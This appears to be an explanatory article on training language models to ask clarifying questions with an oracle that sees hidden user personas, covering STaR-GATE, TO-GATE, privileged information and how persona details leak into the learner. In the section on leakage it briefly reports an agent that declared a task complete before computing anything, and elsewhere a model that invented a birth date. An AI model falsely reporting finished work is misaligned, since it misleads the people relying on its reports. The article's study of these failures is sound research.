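# Scoring training data with an oracle that knows the user's hidden preferences, and how its knowledge leaks into the trained model

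## What does the oracle know that the learner does not?

Developers sometimes train a language model with information that it will not have once people use it. For an assistant, this information can be a private description of each user. A second model, the oracle, reads the description and supplies answers or scores for training the first model, the learner, which never reads the description itself. The aim is to teach the learner to ask users the right questions. A known side effect, which researchers call leakage, is that the learner writes as though it already had the users' replies.

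*STaR-GATE* (2024), by Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, presents a method for teaching models to ask clarifying questions. One of its example tasks is the request "What must I do to prepare for a job interview?" Its invented users include Zara, an astrophysicist at a research facility in the Andes, and June, who is struggling to keep her small Brooklyn bistro open. Either could make this request. Zara will probably have her interview by video from a mountain, so she should check her internet connection and practise explaining her research. If June's bistro fails and she applies to cook in someone else's kitchen, advice on how to talk about a business that closed would be more useful to her. Nobody can tell from the request alone which advice to give, so a model has to ask or guess. Giving a generic list of tips is also a guess, because it assumes the user is close to average.

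Training a model to ask questions requires someone to answer them and someone to judge their quality. Andukuri and colleagues used language models for all of these roles. The roles differ mainly in whether the prompt includes the user's persona, a one-paragraph description of fewer than ten sentences.

| Role | Sees the persona? | Sees the request? | Sees the conversation? | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
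| Learner | No, only the user's first name | Yes | Yes | Questions, then an answer |
| Simulated user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Replies in the user's voice |
| Oracle | Yes | Yes | No | The gold response, a model answer for this user |
| Judge | Yes | Yes | No | A choice between two answers |

The learner's prompt states that the user's background and preferences are unknown. The simulated user is instructed to keep each reply under three sentences and never to answer the original request. The oracle writes at most ten sentences and is instructed to use the persona only where it is useful.

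The oracle and the judge work without access to the conversation. Zara's persona mentions an anonymous correspondent who sends her puzzling letters, and her gold response compares surprise interview questions to those letters. No sensible question about a job interview would bring up the letters, so the learner could not find out about this part of the gold response by asking good questions. The judge can check an answer against the persona but cannot check whether the user ever mentioned a detail, so it cannot distinguish a lucky guess from something the user told the learner.

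### Probabilities, training and distance

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For Qwen3, a family of open models, the vocabulary has about 150,000 entries, according to Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of one of the training methods discussed below. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole text $y$ after some context $x$ is the product of these numbers, one for each token $y_k$ given the tokens before it:

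$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} p(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

A product of several hundred numbers below one is tiny, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01 and a log-probability of about −4.6. Values closer to zero mean the model assigned the text a higher probability.

The model can score text it did not write. A researcher can give it a finished answer and read off the probability of each token. If the gold response contains the word "astrophysicist", treated here as one token, a model that has read only the interview request might give that word a probability of 0.0001. After reading a conversation in which Zara names her profession, it might give 0.5 (both figures are invented). That change alone would raise the log-probability of the gold response by about 8.5.

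Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers it computes with, to raise the log-probability of a set of example texts, so the model learns to imitate whatever they contain. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own text, receives a score for it, and shifts towards the kind of text that scores well. Robert and Qader describe the trade-off between the two methods. Fine-tuning gives a signal at every token, but on text the model did not produce, so the model can drift once its own writing departs from the examples. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own text, but often gives a single reward for hundreds of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which tokens earned the reward.

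The remaining tool is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far a probability distribution $q$ lies from another distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. It also depends on the order of the distributions. If $p$ gives two candidate tokens 0.9 and 0.1 while $q$ gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 with $p$ first and about 0.51 with $q$ first. In training, putting the teacher's distribution first (the forward KL) rewards the student for covering every option that is reasonably likely under the teacher. If the student's distribution comes first (the reverse KL), the student can settle on one of those options and drop the others. Developers use the divergence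 to pull a model towards a teacher, or to keep it close to an earlier version of itself so that it doesn't lose existing abilities.

### Information for the classroom only

The idea of giving a teacher more information than the student will ever have predates language models. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vashist and Vapnik (2009) observed that the teacher in ordinary machine learning does almost nothing but label examples, whereas a human teacher also gives explanations, comments and comparisons. They proposed supplying such material alongside the training examples. Researchers now call it privileged information, a term that covers anything an oracle, teacher, judge or critic can use during training but the learner will not have when it is used.

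*Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of a hospital that wants to predict, before an operation, how a patient will be doing three weeks after it. The hospital's records on past patients also describe complications during surgery and symptoms in the following weeks. Those facts aren't available before a new operation, so the prediction rule cannot take them as input, but they can still help a computer find a better rule. Each training example is a triplet $(x, x^*, y)$ of the ordinary input, the extra information and the correct label. The lecture notes *Learning with nontrivial Teacher* (Vapnik and Garg, 2013) state the defining condition of the approach, which is that the final classifier is a function of $x$ alone.

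How can $x^*$ help if it then disappears? Vapnik's answer builds on the support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two classes with a boundary. Real data rarely separate cleanly, so the algorithm allows each training example $i$ a certain amount of slack, $\xi_i$, and minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 - \xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0,$$

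where $w$ fixes the boundary and $C$ sets the price of slack. With $m$ examples the algorithm must estimate $m$ slacks as well as $w$, all from the same data. The modified version computes each slack from the privileged information instead, as a function $\xi(x^*_i)$ from a restricted family. The extra description thus serves to estimate how difficult an example is, and a messy case distorts the boundary less. The finished rule is the sign of $w \cdot x$, with no trace of $x^*$ in it.

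The best-known trial used handwritten fives and eights, reduced to 10-by-10-pixel images (Gavrilov's slides *SVM+*, 2012). Vapnik asked Natalia Pavlovich, a professor of Russian poetry, to write a short poem about each of 100 digits. She then graded the digits on 21 attributes drawn from her poems, such as aggressiveness and stability. *Teaching Me Softly* (2013), an article in Nautilus, reports that a task that might have needed 100,000 samples might now need only 300. Those numbers look more like a theoretical comparison by Vapnik and Izmailov than a result of the digit experiment. Vapnik and Izmailov give almost the same pair, 100,000 against 320, when they compare two rates at which error shrinks with more data, and they prove the faster rate for an ideal teacher who supplies the true slacks.

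Robert and Qader draw the rule from this early work that the extra information should help the student learn, but the student should not copy it. In the interview request, $x$ is the request together with the conversation, and $x^*$ is the persona. The analogy is poor in one respect, because the digit classifier only had to output "five" or "eight", and neither label contains anything from Pavlovich's poems. Zara's gold response mentions the Andes, the sailing and the letters, so the text treated as correct in training contains the privileged information. Whether the learner picks it up depends on how the developer uses that text.

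### Four uses of an oracle

The most direct way to use the oracle's gold response is to fine-tune the learner to write it. The learner must then reproduce every detail in that response, including details that never came up in the conversation.

A developer can also keep the gold response out of the training text and use it to score conversations instead. STaR-GATE simulates ten conversations for each pair of user and request, scores each one by how probable the gold response is after it, and fine-tunes the learner on the highest-scoring conversation. The learner trains on its own questions, and the oracle's knowledge enters only through the choice of conversation.

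The oracle can instead be a model that has read the persona and rates the learner's conversation or answer. Reinforcement learning then uses the rating as a reward. Andukuri and colleagues used their judge only to test the trained model, but a developer could also train on such ratings.

The fourth use draws on the oracle's token probabilities. In on-policy self-distillation, the subject of Robert and Qader's review, the teacher is a copy of the learner that differs only in having privileged information in its prompt. In mathematics, where the method began, this information is usually the problem's reference solution. The learner generates an answer without it. The teacher then computes its own next-token distribution at each position in that answer, and training reduces the KL divergence between the teacher's and learner's distributions.

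These uses differ greatly in how much of the oracle's knowledge can pass to the learner. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and choosing the best of ten conversations carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A gold response carries a whole paragraph. By Robert and Qader's figures, a self-distilling teacher returns about 150,000 probabilities at each of up to 1,024 positions. A narrow channel limits what a single persona can contribute, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because small updates in the same direction add up over thousands of examples.

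*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (Su, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently because it covers only cases where the better-informed model is the learner itself with extra text in its prompt. It separates methods where the learner matches that model's output, methods where that model rescales a reward, and methods where it generates the training attempts. The paper's own method is of the third kind. It keeps the extra text in the prompt while the learner trains on those attempts, so the training objective never requires the learner to match output written with information it cannot see.

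### When the advantage leaks

Leakage occurs when the learner acts as though it had information that only the oracle had. Suppose a user says only that he has an interview on Tuesday, and the learner advises him to go sailing beforehand because it calms him. Nothing in the conversation supports the claim that sailing calms him, even if it happens to be true.

The learner often picks up the manner of a well-informed answer without its substance. Su and colleagues show this with a software agent on a task about music recommendations. With an instruction in its prompt, the agent fetched the recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. After training to match that behaviour, and without the instruction, it kept the brisk two-step form but queried playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before computing anything and submitted a variable it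 had never assigned a value. In mathematics, the leak can appear in the wording. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students who saw only the question wrote phrases such as "the given solution".

A learner can legitimately gain a lot from an oracle. It may learn that asking about the industry improves interview advice, or that most users who want a recipe care about cooking time. These general facts about people can justify a question or a tentative suggestion in a new conversation. The learner can also use a private fact once the user has disclosed it. Leakage occurs when the learner treats a fact about a particular user as known, even though it had no way of learning it.

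Context distillation, another common technique, also trains a model to behave as though it had read a text that it cannot see, but does so on purpose. As *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) defines it, the teacher has a prompt that the student lacks, and training builds the prompt's effect into the student's weights. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) did this with a system prompt for medical questions and another for safety classification, so that the model would no longer need the prompt.

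Whether the student can match the teacher depends on whether the hidden text varies between examples. With a fixed instruction, the teacher's behaviour depends only on the request, which the student also sees, so a student with enough capacity can match it. A persona changes from user to user. For the same interview request, the teacher gives Zara's answer on one occasion and June's on another, and no function of the request can equal both. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) expresses the shortfall as a conditional mutual information, $I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$, which measures how much the privileged information $R$ would add to a prediction of the next token $Y_t$, given the prompt $X$ and the text so far. It is zero when $R$ is constant, and no amount of training removes it when it is positive. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites earlier work that traces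 failures in mathematics to this dependence on the individual case, because a student without the private information learns an average of its teachers. The resulting loss in performance is called the imitation gap.

Weights can store a text that differs from case to case if each case has its own weights, and *Doc-to-LoRA* mentions such specialised models as an application. A developer could likewise train a separate copy of an assistant for each user, and it would be legitimate for Zara's copy to store the information about the sailing. But if one set of weights serves both women, the model can't tell which persona applies until one of them says something about herself.

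## How does log-probability filtering pick training conversations?

STaR-GATE trains the learner to get users to say what matters for their request. It is named after two earlier methods, STaR and GATE. In GATE (Generative Active Task Elicitation), proposed in 2023, a language model finds out what users want by asking them questions in plain language, instead of relying on them to write a complete prompt. According to Andukuri and colleagues, this took users less effort than prompting and worked at least as well. But models that are only told to ask questions often ask poor ones, and the usual training on human preferences may make this worse because it mostly rewards answering immediately.

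STaR-GATE takes its training loop from STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner of 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers. The developer fine-tunes the model on the reasoning that ends in the correct answer, then repeats the process. STaR-GATE uses conversations instead of reasoning. Advice about a job interview has no single correct answer, so Andukuri and colleagues replaced STaR's yes-or-no check with a graded score.

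### From ten conversations to one

Before training starts, GPT-4 acts as the oracle and writes a gold response $g$ for every pair of a task $t$ and a persona $u$. These responses stay the same throughout. A training round then has five steps for each pair:

1. The current learner holds ten conversations about the task with the simulated user. Each lasts one to three turns, and a turn consists of one question and one reply.
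2. The untrained model reads the task and a conversation $s$, and computes $\log p_{\text{base}}(g \mid t, s)$, the log-probability score. It does this for all ten conversations.
3. The developer keeps the conversation with the highest score and discards the other nine.
4. The current learner reads the kept conversation and writes its own answer to the task.
5. The developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the untrained model on the questions and the answer. This copy becomes the learner for the next round.

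The quantity that the procedure tries to raise is the average score over all tasks and personas:

$$J = \sum_{t}\sum_{u} \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\log p_{\text{base}}(g_{t,u} \mid t, s)\big]$$

Suppose that in one of Zara's ten conversations the learner asks how she usually deals with nerves, and the gold response then has a log-probability of −210. In another, the learner asks about her field and where she works, and the log-probability is −198 (the numbers are invented). The difference is 12, and $e^{12}$ is about 163,000, so the gold response is about 163,000 times as probable after the second conversation as after the first, and the filter ranks the second higher.

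A ratio that large can come from small gains on each token. If the gold response has 150 tokens, a gain of 12 averages 0.08 per token, which makes each token about 8% more probable. The gain can also be uneven, with one relevant fact supplying most of it, as the example of the word "astrophysicist" showed.

Longer texts normally have lower log-probabilities, because each extra token adds a negative number to the sum. Length can't distort the choice between Zara's conversations, since both scores are for the same gold response. Dividing both scores by 150 gives −1.40 and −1.32, which keeps their order. Length would distort a comparison between Zara's score and June's, but the filter only compares conversations from the same pair.

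The log-probability sum does not include the conversation's own tokens, so a long conversation incurs no penalty, and three replies will usually disclose more than one. If the ten conversations for a pair had different lengths, the filter would therefore tend to keep the longest. Andukuri and colleagues spread the conversations evenly over one, two and three turns so that the learner would not adapt to a single length. In their test set, each length has about 166 pairs, which suggests that they fixed the length per pair.

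### Why the scorer stays frozen

The scoring model stays frozen while the learner changes from round to round, so a higher score for the same gold response can only come from a different conversation. If the learner scored its own conversations, the scores could rise without any improvement in its questions. For example, a learner whose style had drifted towards GPT-4's would assign a higher probability to every gold response, whatever the user had said. This would do little harm within one set of ten conversations, because all ten scores would rise about equally, but it would make the scores useless for measuring progress across rounds.

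Recent work on agents that read documents over several turns uses a similar design. In *CIGPO* (2026), a frozen reference model computes the log-probability of the true answer $y^*$ to a question $q$ before and after the agent reads each piece of evidence $e_t$. The difference is the reward for that turn:

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid q, e_1, \dots, e_{t-1})$$

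When these rewards are added up, every log-probability cancels except the last one and the one before any reading. The starting value is the same for every attempt at a question, so the total ranks attempts the same way a single final score would. Unlike a single score, the separate rewards show which turn produced the gain. STaR-GATE doesn't score turns separately, so if a kept conversation contains one useful question and two pointless ones, the learner trains on all three. *CIGPO* departs from the sum on the last turn, where the reward is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the true one.

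*A$^2$TGPO* (2026) also scores turns by the change in the probability of the true answer, but it takes that probability from the model being trained instead of a frozen scorer, and normalises it for the answer's length.

### What the learner trains on

The fine-tuning text contains the questions, the user's replies and the learner's answer, but Andukuri and colleagues mask the replies. The replies remain in the learner's context, but its predictions of them do not count towards the loss. Without the mask, fine-tuning would teach the learner to produce the user's half of the conversation too. Each training persona appears with 250 tasks, so the learner would practise predicting the same person's biography up to 250 times in one round. Its prompt also includes the user's first name, so it could come to associate that name with the biography.

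The learner's own answer is there to prevent a different failure. A model that trains only on questions forgets how to answer and keeps asking. To avoid this, Andukuri and colleagues add what they call response regularization, a penalty on how far the new learner's answers $r$ move from those of the previous round's learner:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(r \mid t, s)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(r \mid t, s)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\log p_{\text{old}}(r \mid t,s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_{\text{old}}}\big[\log p_{\text{new}}(r \mid t,s)\big]$$

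The first term on the right does not depend on the new learner, so training can reduce the divergence only by raising the probability that the new learner assigns to answers the old learner would write. Ordinary fine-tuning on such answers does this without a separate calculation of the penalty. Andukuri and colleagues use one answer per pair, generated by taking the most probable token at every step, so it only roughly approximates the average in the formula.

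This choice also limits leakage. The old learner writes its answer after reading the conversation, without seeing the persona or the gold response. If the answer mentions telescopes, either Zara brought them up or the learner guessed. Andukuri and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the gold response, and the resulting model gave answers with invented personal details. But the filter doesn't catch bad guesses in the self-written answer, because it selects the conversation before the learner writes the answer, which then goes into the training set unchecked.

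### The data

The tasks are 550 requests from an open dataset of prompts for assistants. The answer depends heavily on the user for some requests ("Can you recommend me a good book to read") and hardly at all for others ("How do I get ahold of my Congressman"). GPT-4 wrote the 110 personas, with examples from an existing collection as a guide. The prompt specified characters who could appear in a story with a complex plot, which may explain why one persona is an astrophysicist who is preparing for an interview and receiving mysterious letters.

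Andukuri and colleagues split this material into two training halves of 250 tasks and 50 personas each, and a test set of 50 tasks and 10 personas. Pairing every task with every persona within each part gives 12,500 + 12,500 + 500 = 25,500 triples of task, persona and gold response. A training round uses one half, which gives the learner 125,000 conversations, and the filter keeps 12,500 of them.

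The rounds alternate between the two halves, and each starts again from the untrained model, so the learner never generates conversations with personas from its own fine-tuning data. The first learner trains on one half and generates conversations with personas from the other. The second learner trains only on those conversations, then generates conversations with personas from the first half for the third round. If the developer kept fine-tuning the same copy, it would already have trained on the personas in the third-round conversations, and some of its questions might look perceptive only because it had memorized the person's details.

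### How much better the answers became

On the test set, the score of the gold response rose over the rounds. The score was much lower when the replies came from a different persona, but it also rose, so part of the gain does not depend on the particular user.

A higher score does not guarantee that the learner's answers improve. Andukuri and colleagues tested this by having the trained and untrained models each hold their own conversation and then answer the request. GPT-4 read the persona and picked the more suitable answer, so a trained model that was no better would win about 50% of the time. The win rate peaked at 72% after two rounds of training, and most of the improvement came in the first.

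| Learner | Oracle | Simulated user in the test | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x7B, as in training | 72% after two rounds |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | 65% after two rounds |
| Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | Gemma 7B | 62% after one round |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | 66% after one round |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 65% after one round |

Each win rate in the main experiment is an average over about 300 comparisons, so a 72% win rate has a standard error of roughly 2.6 percentage points. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is less clear how far it extends beyond the ten test personas. GPT-4 invented the personas, wrote the gold responses and judged the answers, so the result shows agreement with one model's idea of what would suit an imaginary person.

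The lower win rates with other simulated users suggest that the learner adapted partly to the one it trained with. Andukuri and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B are worse at role-playing. They recommend that future work train with several simulated users, which would help separate the two explanations.

In the last two rows of the table, replacing GPT-4 as the oracle with the far less capable Llama 3 8B lowered the result by only one point, which is well within sampling error if these figures also come from about 300 comparisons. The oracle seems to be useful mainly because it is given the persona, and a small model given the same persona can do the job about as well. Andukuri and colleagues describe this experiment as exploratory.

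Better questions account for only part of the 72%. In another test, the untrained model wrote the answers after reading the trained model's conversations. Its win rate over the fully untrained setup reached 57% after two rounds and fell back to 50% after the third. Andukuri and colleagues explain that the untrained model had never learned to use a conversation when answering. This explanation is incomplete, because the first-round training answers came from the untrained model itself. Fine-tuning on them may have made the model do more consistently what it already did on its better attempts, but the experiments don't show whether this happened.

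In a published example, the learner before training asks Zara about the industry, the role and the company culture, then gives her ten fairly standard tips. After training, it also asks about her strengths and weaknesses. The simulated Zara replies that she finds it hard to explain her work in plain language, and the learner's first tip is to practise doing so with a friend. The simulated user made up this difficulty, which isn't in the persona, but the learner was right to use it because, as far as it could know, it was a fact about the user.

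These models are all old by 2026 standards. The GPT-4 version dates from June 2023, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B from the same year, and Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B from the first half of 2024. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) updates the data with 1,000 new test cases and uses DeepSeek-v3.2 as both simulated user and oracle. It uses these cases to test other models, and the oracle grades each answer from 1 to 10, so the results are not comparable with STaR-GATE's win rates. The filter might help a stronger model less, because if all ten conversations already contain good questions, training on the best one would improve the model little.

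### Training against the worst conversation

STaR-GATE discards nine out of ten conversations, so the learner gets no evidence of what to avoid. Dou and Liu (2025) argue in *TO-GATE* that training therefore doesn't penalise irrelevant questions. Their method keeps both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring conversation. The learner writes an answer for each, which gives a good and a bad set of questions ($q_w$ and $q_l$) and a good and a bad answer ($o_w$ and $o_l$).

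The learner first goes through ordinary fine-tuning on the good conversation, much as in STaR-GATE. A second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train a model on pairs of better and worse texts without building a separate reward model. For the questions, the loss is

$$L_c = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q_w \mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_w \mid t)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q_l \mid t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q_l \mid t)}\right)$$

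where $\pi_\theta$ is the learner, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from the end of the fine-tuning stage, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Dou and Liu set $\beta$ to 0.1. At the start the two models agree, both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.693. If the learner then makes the good questions twice as probable as the copy does and the bad ones half as probable, the loss falls to about 0.626. A loss $L_o$ of the same form applies to the two answers, and the total is

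$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda} L_c + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} L_o$$

As printed, the answer loss conditions $o_w$ and $o_l$ on the task alone, without the conversation. This is probably shorthand, since training on the literal formula would teach the learner to write Zara's answer before she had told it anything beyond her request.

In the version published at the AI conference AAAI, Dou and Liu (2026) compare the method with STaR-GATE and with DPO without the fine-tuning stage. GPT-4 judges every pair of answers in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the answer it reads first. The figures are averages over the two orders.

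| Learner | DPO alone | STaR-GATE | TO-GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 61.33% | 73.83% | 83.15% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.57% | 77.76% | 81.50% |

Dou and Liu's run of STaR-GATE on Mistral 7B comes close to the original 72%, which is some evidence that the result is repeatable. TO-GATE improves on STaR-GATE by 9.32 points with Mistral but by less than four with Gemma. With about 300 comparisons per figure, as in the original study, the difference for Gemma could easily be chance. DPO alone does worst with both models. Dou and Liu attribute this to noise in the automatically generated conversations, which does less harm when the model is fine-tuned first.

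Removing the contrast between good and bad questions lowers the win rate with Mistral from 83.15% to 77.50%, while removing the separate treatment of answers lowers it only to 81.00%. The penalty on bad questions therefore seems to matter more. But the "worst" conversation is only the lowest-scoring of ten, so even when all ten are sensible, the learner still trains against one of them, perhaps because the simulated user happened to give a dull reply. Dou and Liu do not test this weakness.

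There are also problems in the reporting. Two tables in the AAAI version give different values, 89.90 and 89.97, for the same result in one of the two orders, and only 89.97 yields the average of 83.15. STaR-GATE's average for Gemma should be about 77.67 according to the paper's own columns. Neither error changes the ranking. More seriously, the preprint reports three rounds of training with $\lambda = 0.33$, which puts a quarter of the weight on the answers, while the AAAI version reports four rounds with $\lambda = 2$, which puts two thirds on them. Yet the win rates for Mistral are identical to the second decimal place. Different settings are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one version probably describes the runs incorrectly. The overall comparison with STaR-GATE is therefore more trustworthy than the reported training settings.

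### Checking the reply instead

A developer who knows exactly which fact is missing can use a simpler filter. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, set up this situation with trivia questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. They deleted one necessary fact and let a model ask one question about what was missing. Another model then chose the reply from a list containing the deleted fact, the other relevant facts and, on average, 39 irrelevant ones.

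For training, Llama 3 8B kept generating questions for each example until one drew out the deleted fact, up to a limit of 40 attempts, with more randomness on each attempt. Toles and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the questions that succeeded. They measured the result by recovery, the share of the lost performance that the reply restores:

$$\rho = 100 \cdot \frac{R(x_r) - R(x_i)}{R(x_c) - R(x_i)}$$

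Here $R$ is the word overlap between a third model's final answer and the correct one. That model reads either the incomplete facts ($x_i$), the incomplete facts plus the reply ($x_r$) or the complete facts ($x_c$). Training raised recovery from 26.9% to 37.2%, compared with 41.7% for the much larger GPT-4o. A dummy program that repeated the trivia question scored 22.5%, so the untrained model's questions had very little value. On a smaller test set, questions written by one of the paper's authors reached 84.4%, compared with 39.1% for the trained model's.

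The training improved what the filter measured more than it improved the final answers. On the 400 questions of the smaller set, the trained model drew out the deleted fact 189 times and GPT-4o 145 times, but the final answer improved in 72 cases for the trained model and 80 for GPT-4o. Toles and colleagues also tried keeping a question only if the final answer improved. They found no statistically significant gain, possibly because the final answer depends on too many other things to be a good measure of any one question.

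STaR-GATE's score falls between these two filters. It targets the final answer but measures how much more probable that answer becomes, so a conversation that helps a little still ranks above one that doesn't help. It also works when nobody could name the single missing fact, as with Zara's interview. The drawback is that the target is a whole paragraph written by GPT-4, and every phrase in it affects the score.

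Even a strict check on the reply does not cover the rest of the learner's text. When asked whether Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively was born first, the trained model correctly requested Lively's date of birth. It then added that she was born in 1947, but the correct year is 1933. The filter would accept both the question and the invented date, because the question draws out the right fact.

All these filters also share a ceiling, since they can only select from questions that the learner already asks. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, make this criticism of STaR-GATE and similar methods, whose training signal comes from language models or rules of thumb and so gives no guarantee of near-optimal questions. Their alternative is a teacher that calculates which question to ask. It maintains a probability for each possible hidden state $\theta$, such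 as a user's tastes in film, and picks the question $a$ with the highest expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(a) = H\big[p(y \mid a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H\big[p(y \mid \theta, a)\big]$$

The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the reply $y$ is. A question scores well if its reply is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict for someone who knew the user. If every user would say yes, the question is worthless. Unlike STaR-GATE's score, this one averages over all possible replies, so a question gets no extra credit because one user happened to give a revealing answer.

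Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this teacher's questions and running estimates. In a film task with ten questions per user, the average position of the recommended film, on a scale where 0 is the user's favourite, improved from 0.50 to 0.10, close to the teacher's 0.07. The teacher sees only the user's replies, not their hidden tastes, so the learner can in principle copy everything it does without acquiring knowledge it shouldn't have. However, the teacher's calculation needs a complete mathematical description of what users might want and how they would reply, which exists for eight film attributes but not for interview advice. The learner's skill also did not carry over to a type of task it had not trained on.

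## What does the log-probability score measure, and when does it reward a lucky guess?

STaR-GATE's score doesn't need a mathematical description of users. Averaged over many users, it gives an information-theoretic lower bound on how much a conversation reveals about the gold response. But the filter picks the highest-scoring conversation for each user separately instead of using that average, so it may pick one with a question that happened to suit this user but would be useless for most others.

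### A lower bound on information

The entropy $H$ of a quantity is the average of $-\log p$ over its possible values. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If a user is equally likely to be any of ten types, the entropy of the type is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats.

Let $T$ be the task, $G$ the gold response and $S$ the conversation. The mutual information between $G$ and $S$ is the uncertainty about the gold response that disappears when someone reads the conversation:

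$$I(G;S\mid T) = H(G\mid T) - H(G\mid T,S)$$

The last term depends on the true probability of each gold response after each conversation, which nobody knows. The developer only has the frozen scorer's probabilities. Wrong probabilities raise the average of $-\log p$, and the excess equals the KL divergence with the true distribution first and the scorer's second. Let $\varepsilon_S$ be the average of that divergence, and let $J$ now be the average score per pair, which is the sum from the previous section divided by the number of pairs. Then

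$$-J = H(G\mid T,S) + \varepsilon_S,$$

and combining the two equations gives

$$H(G\mid T) + J \;=\; I(G;S\mid T) - \varepsilon_S \;\le\; I(G;S\mid T).$$

The left-hand side is the lower bound on the mutual information, and the gap between them equals the scorer's error. The oracle writes the gold responses before training, so training doesn't change $H(G\mid T)$, and a learner that raises $J$ also raises the bound.

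Suppose Zara and June are the only users, both equally likely, and the oracle has written one response for each. The initial uncertainty is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and a conversation that makes clear who is speaking removes all of it. If the scorer then gives the right response a probability of 0.8, $J$ is $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ and the bound is 0.47 nats. The bound is 0.22 nats too low because the scorer should have given that response a probability of 1.

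With whole paragraphs, the bound is too loose to be useful as a number. Scores can lie around −200, as in the invented example of Zara's two conversations, and $H(G\mid T)$ is unknown because it includes all the ways GPT-4 could have worded the same advice. A developer can measure something else, the gain over the score without any conversation, $J_0 = \mathbb{E}\log p_{\text{base}}(G\mid T)$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the scorer's error in that case, then

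$$J - J_0 = I(G;S\mid T) + (\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_S).$$

The gain therefore has two sources. The conversation can reveal something about the user, or it can improve the scorer's predictions of gold responses in general, for example by shifting probability from numbered lists to short, personal paragraphs. The second source can be large. If the ten test personas were the only possible users, no conversation could reveal more than 2.30 nats about which one was speaking, and any average gain beyond that would have to come from lower scorer error.

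*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) relates a similar difference to predictive V-information, a measure that counts only the information a given kind of model can use. A conversation in Croatian might reveal as much about Zara as one in English, but it would raise the score less if the scorer reads Croatian badly.

The mutual information term is also the expected information gain of the conversation. For a single question $Q$ in a context $x$, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, write it as

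$$I(G^*;A\mid Q,x) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[H(G^*\mid x) - H(G^*\mid x,Q,A)\big],$$

where $G^*$ is the user's true goal and $A$ the reply. The teacher of Li, Chang and Garcia, described at the end of the previous section, computes the same kind of quantity from the other side, as uncertainty about the reply. Mutual information is symmetric, so the two forms agree, and *CLARINET* (2024), a method for finding an item in a collection by asking about it, uses this to simplify its calculation.

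*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) uses an older, related measure. It ranks clarifying questions by their expected value of perfect information, which is how much better off the asker would be after hearing a reply, averaged over the possible replies. If benefit is measured by the log-probability the asker gives to the truth, this equals the expected information gain. With other measures of benefit the two can differ, since a reply can reveal a lot about a user without changing the best advice.

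STaR-GATE's score uses only one simulated user's replies, so it approximates expected information gain only when averaged over many users.

### The score against the evidence

The score rose over the rounds even when the replies came from the wrong persona, though it stayed much lower than with the right one. Andukuri and colleagues expected this because the personas overlap. June runs a bistro and likes music, and another persona, Reece, likes jazz and is learning to cook, so a question that draws out June's tastes may also help to predict Reece's gold response. Given the two sources of gain, another explanation is that training may have produced questions that lead the scorer to assign a higher probability to a warmer, more personal answer, whoever replies. Scoring the same questions with blank replies would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

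The score gap between the right and the wrong persona is also a poor estimate of the information in a conversation, because the wrong user's replies lower the score below what it would be without a conversation. In the two-user example, the average log-probability of the correct response is −0.22 after the right user's replies, −0.69 without a conversation and $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$ after the wrong user's replies. The gap of 1.39 nats is about three times the 0.47 nats gained from the right user's replies.

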